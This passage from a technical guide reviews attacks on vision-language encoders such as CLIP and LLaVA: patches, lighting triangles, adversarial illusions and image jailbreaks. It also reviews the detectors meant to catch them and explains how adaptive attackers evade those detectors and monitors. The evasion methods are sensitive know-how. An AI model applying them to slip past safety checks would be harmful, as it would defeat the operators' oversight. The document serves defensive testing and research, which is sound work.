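The original CW attack searches for the smallest change that works. Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead fixed the trade-off between the size of the change and the attack's success in advance, and required images to be misclassified by a wide margin. Their CW images may therefore have changed more than they would have under the original attack. Reporting the median length of the perturbation would show whether they did.

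The Flow attack is a good test of a detector's breadth, but it bends the image, and the resampling this requires blurs fine detail. A detector might therefore catch the attack only by recognising resampled images. To check for this, the tester should also run the detector on clean images bent at random by the same amount.

### Patches

The linear estimate used for small perturbations is very crude for patches, but it gives a starting point. If a patch covers a share a of the image and changes its pixel values by an average of d, its effect is comparable to that of a perturbation over the whole image when

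a · d = ε

The average change is about 0.5 if the original brightness values are evenly spread. For ε = 8/255, this gives about 6% of the image, or a 56 × 56 pixel square in a 224 × 224 image.

Small patches can do better than that. The table shows how often Takahashi and colleagues changed the predictions of their small vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are 64 × 64 pixels.

| Patch | Share of the picture | Success | Similar success over the whole image |
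|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.1% | 15% | 19% at 0.5/255 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.4% | 41% | 39% at 2/255 |
| 8 × 8 | 1.6% | 61% | 65% at 4/255 |

By the linear estimate, the 8 × 8 patch should be as effective as a perturbation budget of about 2/255, and the 4 × 4 patch as effective as a budget of 0.5/255. The patches were two to four times as effective as this estimate predicted.

Whether a patch also shifts the embedding of the whole image depends on how much weight the encoder gives it. CLIP ViT-B/32 cuts an image into 49 squares. Suppose the embedding were a plain average over these squares, and a patch replaced three of them with content unrelated to both the picture and its caption. A caption score of 0.28 would fall to about 0.279, a drop too small for any detector to catch. If the patch instead received half the total weight, the score would fall to about 0.20, low enough to fail the caption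 check in the photo archive example.

CLIP's transformer weights the squares by attention instead of averaging them equally, using a softmax over scores that depend on each square's content. For three squares out of 49 to take half the weight in one attention step, their scores need to be only about 2.7 higher than the others, since 3 × e^2.7 is about 45, close to the combined weight of the other 46 squares. An attacker who can set the pixels freely has a good chance of finding a pattern that scores this high, while a harmless sticker usually won't.

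To build a patch against CLIP, Takahashi and colleagues chose a square of w × w pixels at random in the image. They then used PGD, with the full brightness range as the budget, to minimise the cosine similarity between the image and a prompt such as "a photo of a dog". The attack succeeds if CLIP's highest-scoring class changes. This attack is close to the worst case for a caption check because it lowers the same kind of similarity that the check measures. But it only has to lower the correct class's similarity below that of the next class, and a gap of 0.02 can be enough.

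Their study was mainly about differential attention, a newer design that subtracts one attention map from another, A₁ − λA₂, to cancel irrelevant detail. If a small change to the image affects the two maps in opposite directions, the subtraction adds the effects. When this happens with two equally sensitive maps and λ at its usual starting value of 0.8, the result is 1.8 times as sensitive as A₁ alone. A CLIP model with this design was easier to fool with patches on COCO, but slightly harder on ImageNet. An encoder that ignores clutter in clean images is therefore not necessarily safer to use for checking.

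A fair patch test should vary at least the patch's size and position. Size should be measured after the encoder's preprocessing, since a patch 100 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to about 6 pixels at CLIP's input. Position matters because a 32 × 32 patch can fill one of ViT-B/32's squares or overlap four of them, and because a randomly placed patch may cover the object. For comparison, the tester can put plain grey squares, random noise and pieces of other photographs in the same places. A detector that flags all of these is detecting pasted patches whether or not they are adversarial, which could still be useful, but it may also flag users' ordinary photos that contain stickers or logos.

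There is very little evidence on detecting patches by similarity. Mumcu and Yilmaz report the most detailed results, but only for road signs and an encoder trained on them. Neither Krakover and colleagues nor Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested patches. A detector with a high AUC on PGD may not perform as well on patches.

One plausible way to detect a patch is to cover each part of the image in turn and record how much the similarity to the reference text changes. Covering the patch should cause an unusually large change. With 49 positions and about 5 milliseconds per encoder pass, this would take around a quarter of a second. The method still needs testing, because covering the only dog in a picture of a dog also causes a large change.

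### Light instead of a sticker

An attacker can also shine a light on the scene. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a single translucent triangle of coloured light, described by nine numbers: two for position, one for size, three for colour and three for the corners. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, searches for the triangle that most lowers CLIP's confidence in the right label. It needs only the model's probabilities, not its gradients, and tries up to 50 candidates in each of up to 200 rounds.

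The triangle's corners lie on a circle whose radius is at most a fifth of the image's shorter side, so the triangle covers at most about 5% of the picture. It still lowered accuracy more than earlier attacks with light and shadow. The table gives CLIP's accuracy, in percent, on 300 COCO photographs with 80 possible labels. ITA is an earlier lighting attack that works only on digital images.

| CLIP version | Clean | Shadow | ITA | Triangle |
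|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 29 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 82 | 64 | 23 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 95 | 84 | 36 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 79 | 51 | 11 |

For these results, the researchers drew the light digitally. To reproduce it in a real scene, they measured how a coloured plastic sheet looked through the camera, then used the sheet with a torch and a cut-out template. They describe this as the first physically deployable attack on vision-language models, though Westerhoff and colleagues had already fooled CLIP with a simpler method, photographs of handwritten notes.

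The study didn't test any detector, but its method suggests which ones would work poorly. The search stops as soon as the correct label is no longer ranked first, so the image's similarity to a true caption may have fallen only a little. The triangle of light is smooth apart from its edges, so prompts about noise would have little to match. A detector that checks the image with a separate encoder is more likely to work, provided the same light doesn't also fool that encoder. Images made to fool one encoder also affected captioning models, reducing caption quality by about 15% for LLaVA-1.6 and 28% for OpenFlamingo. A tester should therefore first measure how often the images also fool the checking encoder.

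### Controls

A detector can separate attacked images from clean ones for reasons that have nothing to do with the attack. These controls help to find out:

- Add random noise of equal size to clean images, either +ε or −ε for each pixel value. For CW, match the Euclidean length instead.
- Take the perturbation made for one picture and add it to another. This keeps the texture of the attack but removes most of its purpose.
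- Compress clean and attacked images as JPEG files at several quality levels, and use the same levels for both.
- Resize both sets in the same way, including a reduction followed by an enlargement.
- Run clean images from another source through the detector with the threshold unchanged.
- Run at least one detector that uses no text on exactly the same images.

Suppose a detector flags 5% of clean images, 65% of FGSM images and 60% of images with random noise. It would then be responding almost entirely to noise in the FGSM images. If it flagged only 8% of the images with random noise, it would be responding to something specific to the attack.

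Compression and resizing can weaken the attack as well as the detector. After applying either one, the tester should run the target model again and record which attacks still work. A drop in the detection rate from 90% to 50% is serious only if the attacks that the detector now misses still fool the target model.

### Detectors that compare no text

The simplest alternatives use the same image embedding as a text-based detector and only ask how far it lies from clean ones. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, apply four classical measures to the embedding z of a new image:

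- The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from z to the k closest embeddings in a batch of clean images.
- Kernel density estimation measures how densely the clean embeddings are packed around z.
- The Mahalanobis distance is √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), where μ is the clean average and Σ the covariance matrix. It counts a shift more heavily in directions where clean images vary little.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) compares the distances r₁ to r_k of the closest neighbours with the largest of them, using −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rⱼ / r_max)].

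A high LID means that even the closest clean images are nearly as far from the new image as its other neighbours are, as if the new image lay outside the region they occupy. For example, LID is about 1.7 when the neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but about 12.5 when they are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that attacks tend to push an image's embedding away from clean ones. Clean embeddings from vision-language models vary mostly along a few directions, and an attack need not shift an embedding along those directions. In a simplified version of the argument, an attack adds a shift δ that is unrelated to where the image lies among the clean ones. The average squared distance to a random clean image then grows by ‖δ‖², because the remaining terms cancel out. The shift is no longer unrelated to the image's position if the attacker aims for the middle of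 the clean region, so the argument doesn't cover that case.

GeoDetect follows GAD-VLP, a 2025 method by the same researchers that uses the same four measures. It reports consistently high AUCs across models and attacks without retraining the encoder. For LID, it trains a small classifier on clean and attacked examples, so that version needs attack data. All four measures did worse than the response-profile detector in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector-aware test. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis versions took about 6 milliseconds per image, hardly more than the encoder alone. If a text-based detector can't beat these two versions on the same images, using text hasn't improved detection.

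Tuning can also greatly affect detectors that use Mahalanobis distances. Krakover and colleagues tested the older detector of this kind, which uses a classifier's features, in two versions, one tuned for each attack and one with fixed settings. Against PGD on ResNet34, the AUC was 0.915 with tuning and 0.131 without. The two versions have identical results on FGSM, which suggests that the fixed settings came from that attack. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, however, even the fixed version had a slightly higher average AUC than A4D over the six attacks used to test both, at 0.834 against 0.828.

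NEARSIDE, the detector from Huang and colleagues, instead uses the target model's internal vector for the last input token in the language model's final layer. It averages the difference in this vector between attacked and clean training pairs to get a single "attacking direction". NEARSIDE flags a new input as an attack if its vector extends far enough in that direction. The training set and each of the three test sets contain 500 pairs per model, made from different pictures and different collections of harmful text. The false-positive rates follow from the reported accuracy and detection rate.

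| Model and test set | Attacks caught | Clean inputs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, HH-rlhf | 78.2% | 9.4% | 84.4% |
| LLaVA, D-corpus | 88.4% | 0.4% | 94.0% |
| LLaVA, Harm-Data | 43.0% | 1.0% | 71.0% |
| MiniGPT-4, HH-rlhf | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.4% |
| MiniGPT-4, D-corpus | 63.2% | 1.0% | 81.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, Harm-Data | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The detector's average accuracy is 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4, while Jailguard's accuracy on the individual test sets ranges from 46% to 58%. Results differ widely between test sets, so the averages alone can be misleading. A check takes 0.14 seconds on LLaVA. The researchers also used a linear map to translate the direction from one model to the other. When they translated it from MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA, accuracy on HH-rlhf was 64.3%, and the detector flagged about half of the clean inputs.

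*PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) detects attacked images from the target model's attention. It asks the model an irrelevant question about every image, such as "Is there a clock?" It ignores the answer itself and records how strongly the answer's first word attends to each of the 32 image tokens in each of the 32 layers, which gives 1,024 numbers. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 clean images and their attacked versions then uses these numbers to decide whether the image was attacked.

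The tests on InstructBLIP used PGD with 20 steps of size 2/255 and a total perturbation limit of 8/255. When the attack targeted the language model's output, as in training, PIP caught 96.5% of 1,000 attacked images and flagged 1% of 1,000 clean ones. When it targeted the image encoder, PIP caught all the attacked images but flagged 10% of the clean ones. Zhang, Xie and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to the unfamiliar attack. That explanation can't be right if both tests used the same classifier and clean images, because changing the attack wouldn't affect the results on clean images. Either something else differed or one of the figures is wrong. Testing one set of clean images once and reporting a single false-positive rate for all attacks would avoid the problem.

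### When attacks are rare

PIP's results also show that when attacks are rarer, they make up a smaller share of the images a detector flags. With 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images, 91% of the flagged images in the encoder test were attacks. With 100 attacked images and the same 1,000 clean ones, the share fell to 50%, although PIP still caught every attack.

Real services probably see far fewer attacks than that. If a share π of all images are attacks, and the detector has a true-positive rate T and a false-positive rate F, the share of flagged images that are attacks is

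πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

In one of its better tests, the response-profile detector caught 93% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, a million images contain 100 attacks. At the tested rates, the detector would catch 93 of them and also flag about 50,000 clean images, so only one flagged image in about 540 would be an attack. A person spending 30 seconds on each flagged image would need more than 400 hours to review them all.

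The table shows the results expected at stricter thresholds if scores for clean and attacked images are normally distributed with equal spread. This assumption fits the AUC of 0.987 reported for that test.

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Attacks among flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 50,000 | 1 in 540 |
| 1% | 79 | 10,000 | 1 in 130 |
| 0.1% | 51 | 1,000 | 1 in 21 |
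| 0.01% | 27 | 100 | 1 in 5 |

The last row is also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms. PIP's test used 1,000 clean images, and the NEARSIDE tests used 500 per set. Even if none of those images caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be several thousand per million.

A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. With a 5% false-positive rate and fully independent errors, it would reduce 50,000 false alarms to 2,500 and still flag 86 of the 93 attacks. But detectors that share an encoder will often wrongly flag the same noisy or heavily textured images, so the tester should measure how many clean images both flag.

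## Testing a detector against attackers who know how it works

Anyone can download CLIP, so an attacker who suspects a similarity check can compute the same score and gradient as the operator. Tests with ordinary FGSM or PGD images don't cover this case, because those attacks don't use the detector's score or gradient.

An informed attacker has to solve a constrained problem. Starting from a clean image x with correct answer y, they look for an image x′ that meets three conditions:

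- ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, so no pixel value changes by more than the budget.
- f(x′) ≠ y, so the target model f gives a wrong answer.
- s(x′) ≤ t, so the suspicion score stays at or below the detector's threshold.

The detector adds only the last condition. It protects the model if few images meet all three conditions, or if such images are hard to find.

When the gap is small, an attacker can meet the extra condition using little of the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 moves the cosine by 0.24 under the illustrative gradient from the one-step calculation. An attacked image that misses the threshold by 0.03 would need about an eighth of that budget, or 1/255 per pixel value, to reach it. That leaves 7/255 for fooling the target model.

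An attacker who knows how the detector works has to fool the target model and evade the detector, and how far these aims conflict depends on the reference text. If the attacker wrote the caption, moving the image's embedding towards the caption's can serve both aims. If the detector uses an independent, true caption and the target model's own encoder, the attacker has to keep the image's embedding close to that caption's while making the model answer wrongly.

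### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with no, limited or full knowledge. An attacker with no knowledge is unaware of the detector. One with limited knowledge knows how the operator built it but lacks its parameters and exact training data, and one with full knowledge has those too. Attacks with full knowledge defeated all ten detectors. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

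One of these detectors was a classifier trained to assign attacked images to a separate class. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks by people who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the combined system, they succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean length of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Another detector used kernel density estimation, one of GeoDetect's four measures, on a classifier's internal features. It was based on the assumption that attacked images lie where clean ones are rare. On CIFAR-10, however, 80% of attacked images had a higher density score than their originals, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector.

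They also attacked a third detector, which switched off random parts of the network, a technique called dropout, and flagged images whose classification varied too much. It still caught 60% of the images from their first adaptive attack. They found that the quantity the attack was optimising varied too much in scale for the search to work well. After they replaced it with a better one, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

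Researchers then began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the developers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so running a standard package such as AutoAttack cannot replace an attack designed for the detector.

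### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust at a budget of ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

Suppose a system labels a clean image x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects the image. Now an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce z. The new classifier works as follows:

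1. Run the system on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

The search always finds an image, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and within that distance the system never accepts an image it has mislabeled, so the classifier's answer is correct. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

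Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because the search is far too large. Tramèr argues that building it would still be a remarkable achievement, since no one knows how to use unlimited computing time to make classifiers more robust, and the main limit seems to be training data. He compared the claims for 14 published detectors with the best robust classifiers at half the perturbation budget. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far better than any known. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the claimed robust accuracy was 75%, at a budget where the implied classifier would have had to beat a record of 30%.

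The same comparison would have raised doubts about Multi-Shield's results under ordinary attacks. The system correctly handled 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 and 92.7% of clean ones. Even if these errors fell on different images, it would be robust on 84.5% of them. The implied classifier would then reach 84.5% at 4/255, while the best one trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached about 79% when Tramèr wrote. The adaptive attack confirmed the doubts by cutting Multi-Shield to 20.4%. The comparison is less exact for detectors based on CLIP, because CLIP learned from far more data than CIFAR-10 contains.

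Detectors can still be useful under Tramèr's proof, which allows them to withstand twice the perturbation budget that a classifier can. Provable defences come close to this twofold difference. One provably robust classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a provably robust detector reached 37% at 8/255.

The proof is also only about whether an undetected attack exists, not how long an attacker needs to find one. A detector that forces the attacker to make thousands of queries, or to guess which encoder the operator uses, can be worth having even if an undetected attack exists for every photograph. The proof doesn't cover patches either. It requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two images is never more than the total distance of going through a third. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, lacks this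 property. Tramèr leaves open whether randomness at test time can make models more robust.

### Steering an image towards a chosen text

Zhang and colleagues call an image an adversarial illusion if it looks unchanged to a person but its embedding matches a text, sound or other input the attacker chose. ImageBind gave the attacker's label to 93% of their altered images at 1/255 and to all of them at 4/255. AudioCLIP did so for 90% at 1/255. Those images had an average similarity of 0.36 to the false label, compared with 0.14 for genuine pairs.

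The illusions also fool models that receive only the embedding. The researchers gave the embeddings of pictures altered at 16/255 to an image generator. A separate classifier assigned 64% of the resulting pictures to the attacker's label and none to the original one. When the generator received embeddings of unaltered pictures, the classifier assigned only 42% of the results to the original label.

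Compressing each image as a JPEG before encoding it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When Zhang and colleagues included an approximation of JPEG compression in the attack's optimisation, its success rate against the protected encoders rose to 88% on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP.

The second defence compares an image's embedding with those of altered copies, as the padding check in TTP and the first stage of VALD do. Across six kinds of alteration, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its altered copies on ImageBind was 0.88 for clean images and 0.37 for illusions. For the illusions built to survive JPEG compression, it was 0.78.

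The attack may have only weakened this check, although Zhang and colleagues consider it defeated because the scores now overlap. If the scores were normally distributed with the reported averages and spreads, the AUC would fall from almost 1 to about 0.8, and a check that used only the JPEG copy would still reach about 0.95. But the attack accounted only for compression, not for the detector's score, so an attack on the detector itself would probably do better.

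Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, clean the image more thoroughly by passing it through a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it). They draw several versions and combine the results by consensus. They report that this brings the attack's success on ImageBind close to zero. The JPEG results are a reason to ask how well this defence works when the attacker also optimises through the generative model. Random sampling should make that harder, but the attacker can average over many samples.

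### FoCLIP and its greyscale check

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, raise an image's similarity to several texts at once. Their attack minimises a sum of three terms:

L = −mean(sᵢ) + α · Var(sᵢ) + β · P

Here sᵢ is the image's cosine similarity to text i. The first term raises the average similarity, and the variance term keeps the attack from favouring a few texts. P penalises pixel values outside a chosen range. This keeps the picture presentable but, unlike a perturbation budget, doesn't keep each pixel close to its original value.

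Chen and colleagues tested the attack on CLIP ViT-L/14, using the titles and artists of ten famous artworks as texts. In the better settings, the average similarity was about 0.66, and the highest, for the *Mona Lisa*, was 0.709. Genuine pairs rarely score much above 0.3. They also report average gains of 42.7% for the artworks and 27.3% for ImageNet classes. These percentages are hard to interpret, because a rise from 0.3 to 0.66 would be a gain of more than 100%.

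The researchers noticed that the altered images lose most of their similarity when converted to greyscale. The average drop was 63.2%, compared with 8.5% for the originals. Their detector measures this change as

D(x) = (1/N) Σ |sᵢ(x) − sᵢ(grey x)|

where N is the number of texts. It flags an image if its similarity is high and both D and the ratio of D to the original similarity exceed their thresholds. With the average drops, a genuine picture at 0.30 would fall to about 0.27, and an altered one at 0.66 to about 0.24.

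The researchers tested the detector on 50 images from each of 25 ImageNet classes, using the originals as clean examples, and reported a figure of 91%. The abstract gives this as accuracy, but the results section gives it as precision (the share of flagged images that are altered). They tuned the thresholds after examining the scores, apparently on the same images, so the figure would probably be lower on new images.

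The greyscale check adds little against images that score 0.66, because a simple upper limit of 0.4 would already catch them. It would be more useful against an attacker who keeps the score in the normal range. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm the method works when altered and original images have similar scores.

They argue that an informed attacker would face conflicting demands, because the similarity has to be high but change little when the image is converted to greyscale, though they didn't test this. The conflict may be mild, because the attacker can aim for a high similarity in both versions. An image that is already greyscale doesn't change when converted, so D is exactly zero and the detector can never flag it. A proper test should therefore include greyscale images.

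### Using several encoders

An operator can check each image with several encoders and flag it if it fails any of the checks. But an attacker who plans for two CLIP architectures can fool both with a single perturbation, so a second encoder helps mainly against attackers who don't know about it or have too small a budget.

An encoder that isn't public offers more protection. Zhang and colleagues needed about 18,000 queries per image on average to raise their success rate on Amazon's Titan from 3% to 42%. This cost $108 per 100 images, or about $2.60 per success. The money is unlikely to deter anyone, but the number of queries might, since 18,000 queries would take six months at 100 uploads a day. The attack also relied on exact similarities, and a service that only accepts or rejects images reveals much less.

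More recent attacks, such as the handwritten notes from 2025 and the triangles of light from 2026, don't need gradients and can exploit weaknesses that many encoders share. For example, adding encoders does little to stop handwritten notes if all the encoders respond to visible words.

Each extra encoder adds roughly 5 milliseconds per image on fast hardware and causes more false alarms. Five checks with independent errors and a 5% false-positive rate each would together flag 23% of clean images. To keep the total at 5%, each check could flag only about 1%, so it would miss more attacks.

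### Choosing an encoder at random

Choosing one encoder at random for each image saves computing time, but it is weaker than using them all. If an image fools a share q of the encoders, an attacker who can submit it n times gets it accepted at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a detector picks one of five encoders at random for each upload, an image that fools only one of them would pass 20% of the time on the first try and 67% of the time within five tries. If all five encoders had to accept the image, it would never pass. Random choice therefore works best when the operator limits repeated uploads.

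Carlini and Wagner's results with dropout are encouraging for randomised detectors in general. On CIFAR-10, the attack had to change images about five times as much as it did with no detector, because each change had to work for nearly every random version of the network. The altered images still looked normal, but Carlini and Wagner considered this the most promising direction among the ten detection methods they tested. The randomised version of MirrorCheck also resisted attack well, though in a very small test.

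### Keeping the prompts secret

Secret prompts add no computation per image, and an operator can replace them by recomputing the detector's statistics on clean images. However, the attacker may not need the exact wording. If an attack moves the image's embedding along the direction of a guessed prompt, the image's similarity to the secret prompt changes by roughly the size of that move times the cosine between the two prompts' embeddings. With a cosine of 0.8, the attack would keep about 80% of its effect.

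This estimate may be too pessimistic for prompts about damage, because their effect depends heavily on the exact wording. A builder can measure the difference by attacking the detector with one set of prompts and scoring the resulting images with another.

Carlini and Wagner tested a similar kind of secrecy by giving the attacker only a substitute network trained on different data. On MNIST, images made to evade the substitute's dropout detector also evaded the real one 90% of the time. Making the changes to the images 15% larger raised this to 98%. Secrecy made little difference in this test because the attack already had to work for many random versions of the network.

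### Robustly trained encoders

An operator can also replace the checking encoder with one trained to resist perturbations. Schlarmann and colleagues made theirs, FARE, by retraining CLIP's image encoder φ to minimise

max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder and the maximum runs over all images z within the training budget of x. The retrained encoder has to place even the worst perturbed version of a picture where the original encoder placed the clean one. The table gives the average zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets, in percent.

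| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

The retraining took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP, and the retrained encoder runs no slower than the original. The main drawback is lower accuracy on unusual pictures. For the version trained at 4/255, accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, so a detector that flags disagreement would raise frequent false alarms on them.

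Transferred attacks mostly failed. Images made at 4/255 to fool LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder reduced its caption score to 3.1. With the milder FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 115.5 on the same images, about as high as on clean ones. An attacker who knows about FARE does much better, as the table shows. Many detector tests also use a perturbation budget twice the largest in the table.

*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) trains the encoder to maximise the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and perturbed images, instead of minimising their squared distance. To stop the encoder from giving every image the same embedding, it holds one of the two embeddings fixed while adjusting the other, then swaps them. This suits a detector that uses only cosines, but the two embeddings have to stay very close, because a difference of 0.02 between two classes' text similarities can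 decide the answer. If the clean and perturbed embeddings have a cosine of c, the similarity to a text can still change by up to √(2(1 − c)), which is 0.14 for c = 0.99 and 0.045 for c = 0.999.

Hossain and Imteaj report better results than FARE's, but the strength of their attack is doubtful. The table compares the two studies' COCO caption scores for LLaVA-1.5. Both robust encoders were trained at 2/255.

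| Encoder | Study | Clean | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Schlarmann and colleagues | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| Original CLIP | Hossain and Imteaj | 121.9 | 13.5 |
| FARE | Schlarmann and colleagues | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| FARE | Hossain and Imteaj | 123.5 | 86.4 |
| Sim-CLIP | Hossain and Imteaj | 125.6 | 93.5 |

FARE kept 28% of its clean score in one study and 70% in the other, at the same budget. The most likely explanation is that the second study used a weaker attack, and Sim-CLIP's lead might not hold up against a stronger one.

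FARE's training penalises the same small shifts in the embedding that detectors such as A4D rely on. An operator who wants to check for traces of noise as well as disagreement between image and text would therefore need an ordinary encoder alongside the robust one. Fooling the robust encoder takes a larger perturbation, which may be easier to detect with the ordinary one. But an attacker can optimise against both encoders, so only an adaptive test can show whether the pair improves detection enough to justify running both.

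### What a credible adaptive test reports

To test a detector credibly, researchers need to state what the attacker knew about the target model, the checking encoders, the prompts, the threshold and any random choices. Carlini and Wagner's levels of attacker knowledge are a good starting point. For a detector built on public models, the result against an attacker with full knowledge matters most. Researchers also need to state the perturbation budget and, for attacks that rely on queries, the maximum number of queries.

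The main result should be the joint success rate, the share of attempts in which the same image fools the target model and passes the detector. It can't be calculated from the two separate rates. If 80 of 100 attack images fool the model and 60 pass the detector, anywhere from 40 to 60 could do both. An AUC under adaptive attack, such as the average of about 0.8 for the response-profile detector, doesn't by itself show how many of the images still fooled the classifier. Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting detection at a false-positive rate of 1%.

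A low joint success rate may only mean that the attack was poor. Several checks can reveal this:

- Run the attack without the detector at the same budget. It should fool an ordinary model almost every time.
- Increase the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps to make the original LLaVA write six chosen sentences, and succeeded in all 150 attempts at 2/255. With 500 steps, the attack was much less successful.
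- Raise the budget. With no limit, an attacker can replace the picture with a genuine one of something else, so a check against the model's own answer should fail nearly every time.
- Try several ways of combining the two aims, since the first one failed against dropout.
- Compare the attackers. If one with limited knowledge succeeds more often than one with full knowledge, the full-knowledge attack has a flaw.
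- Compare the results with published ones for the same model and budget.

Publishing the code lets others try stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the developers hadn't released their code. The number of attempts also matters because it takes about 300 failed attacks in a row to show with 95% confidence that the attack's true success rate is below 1%.
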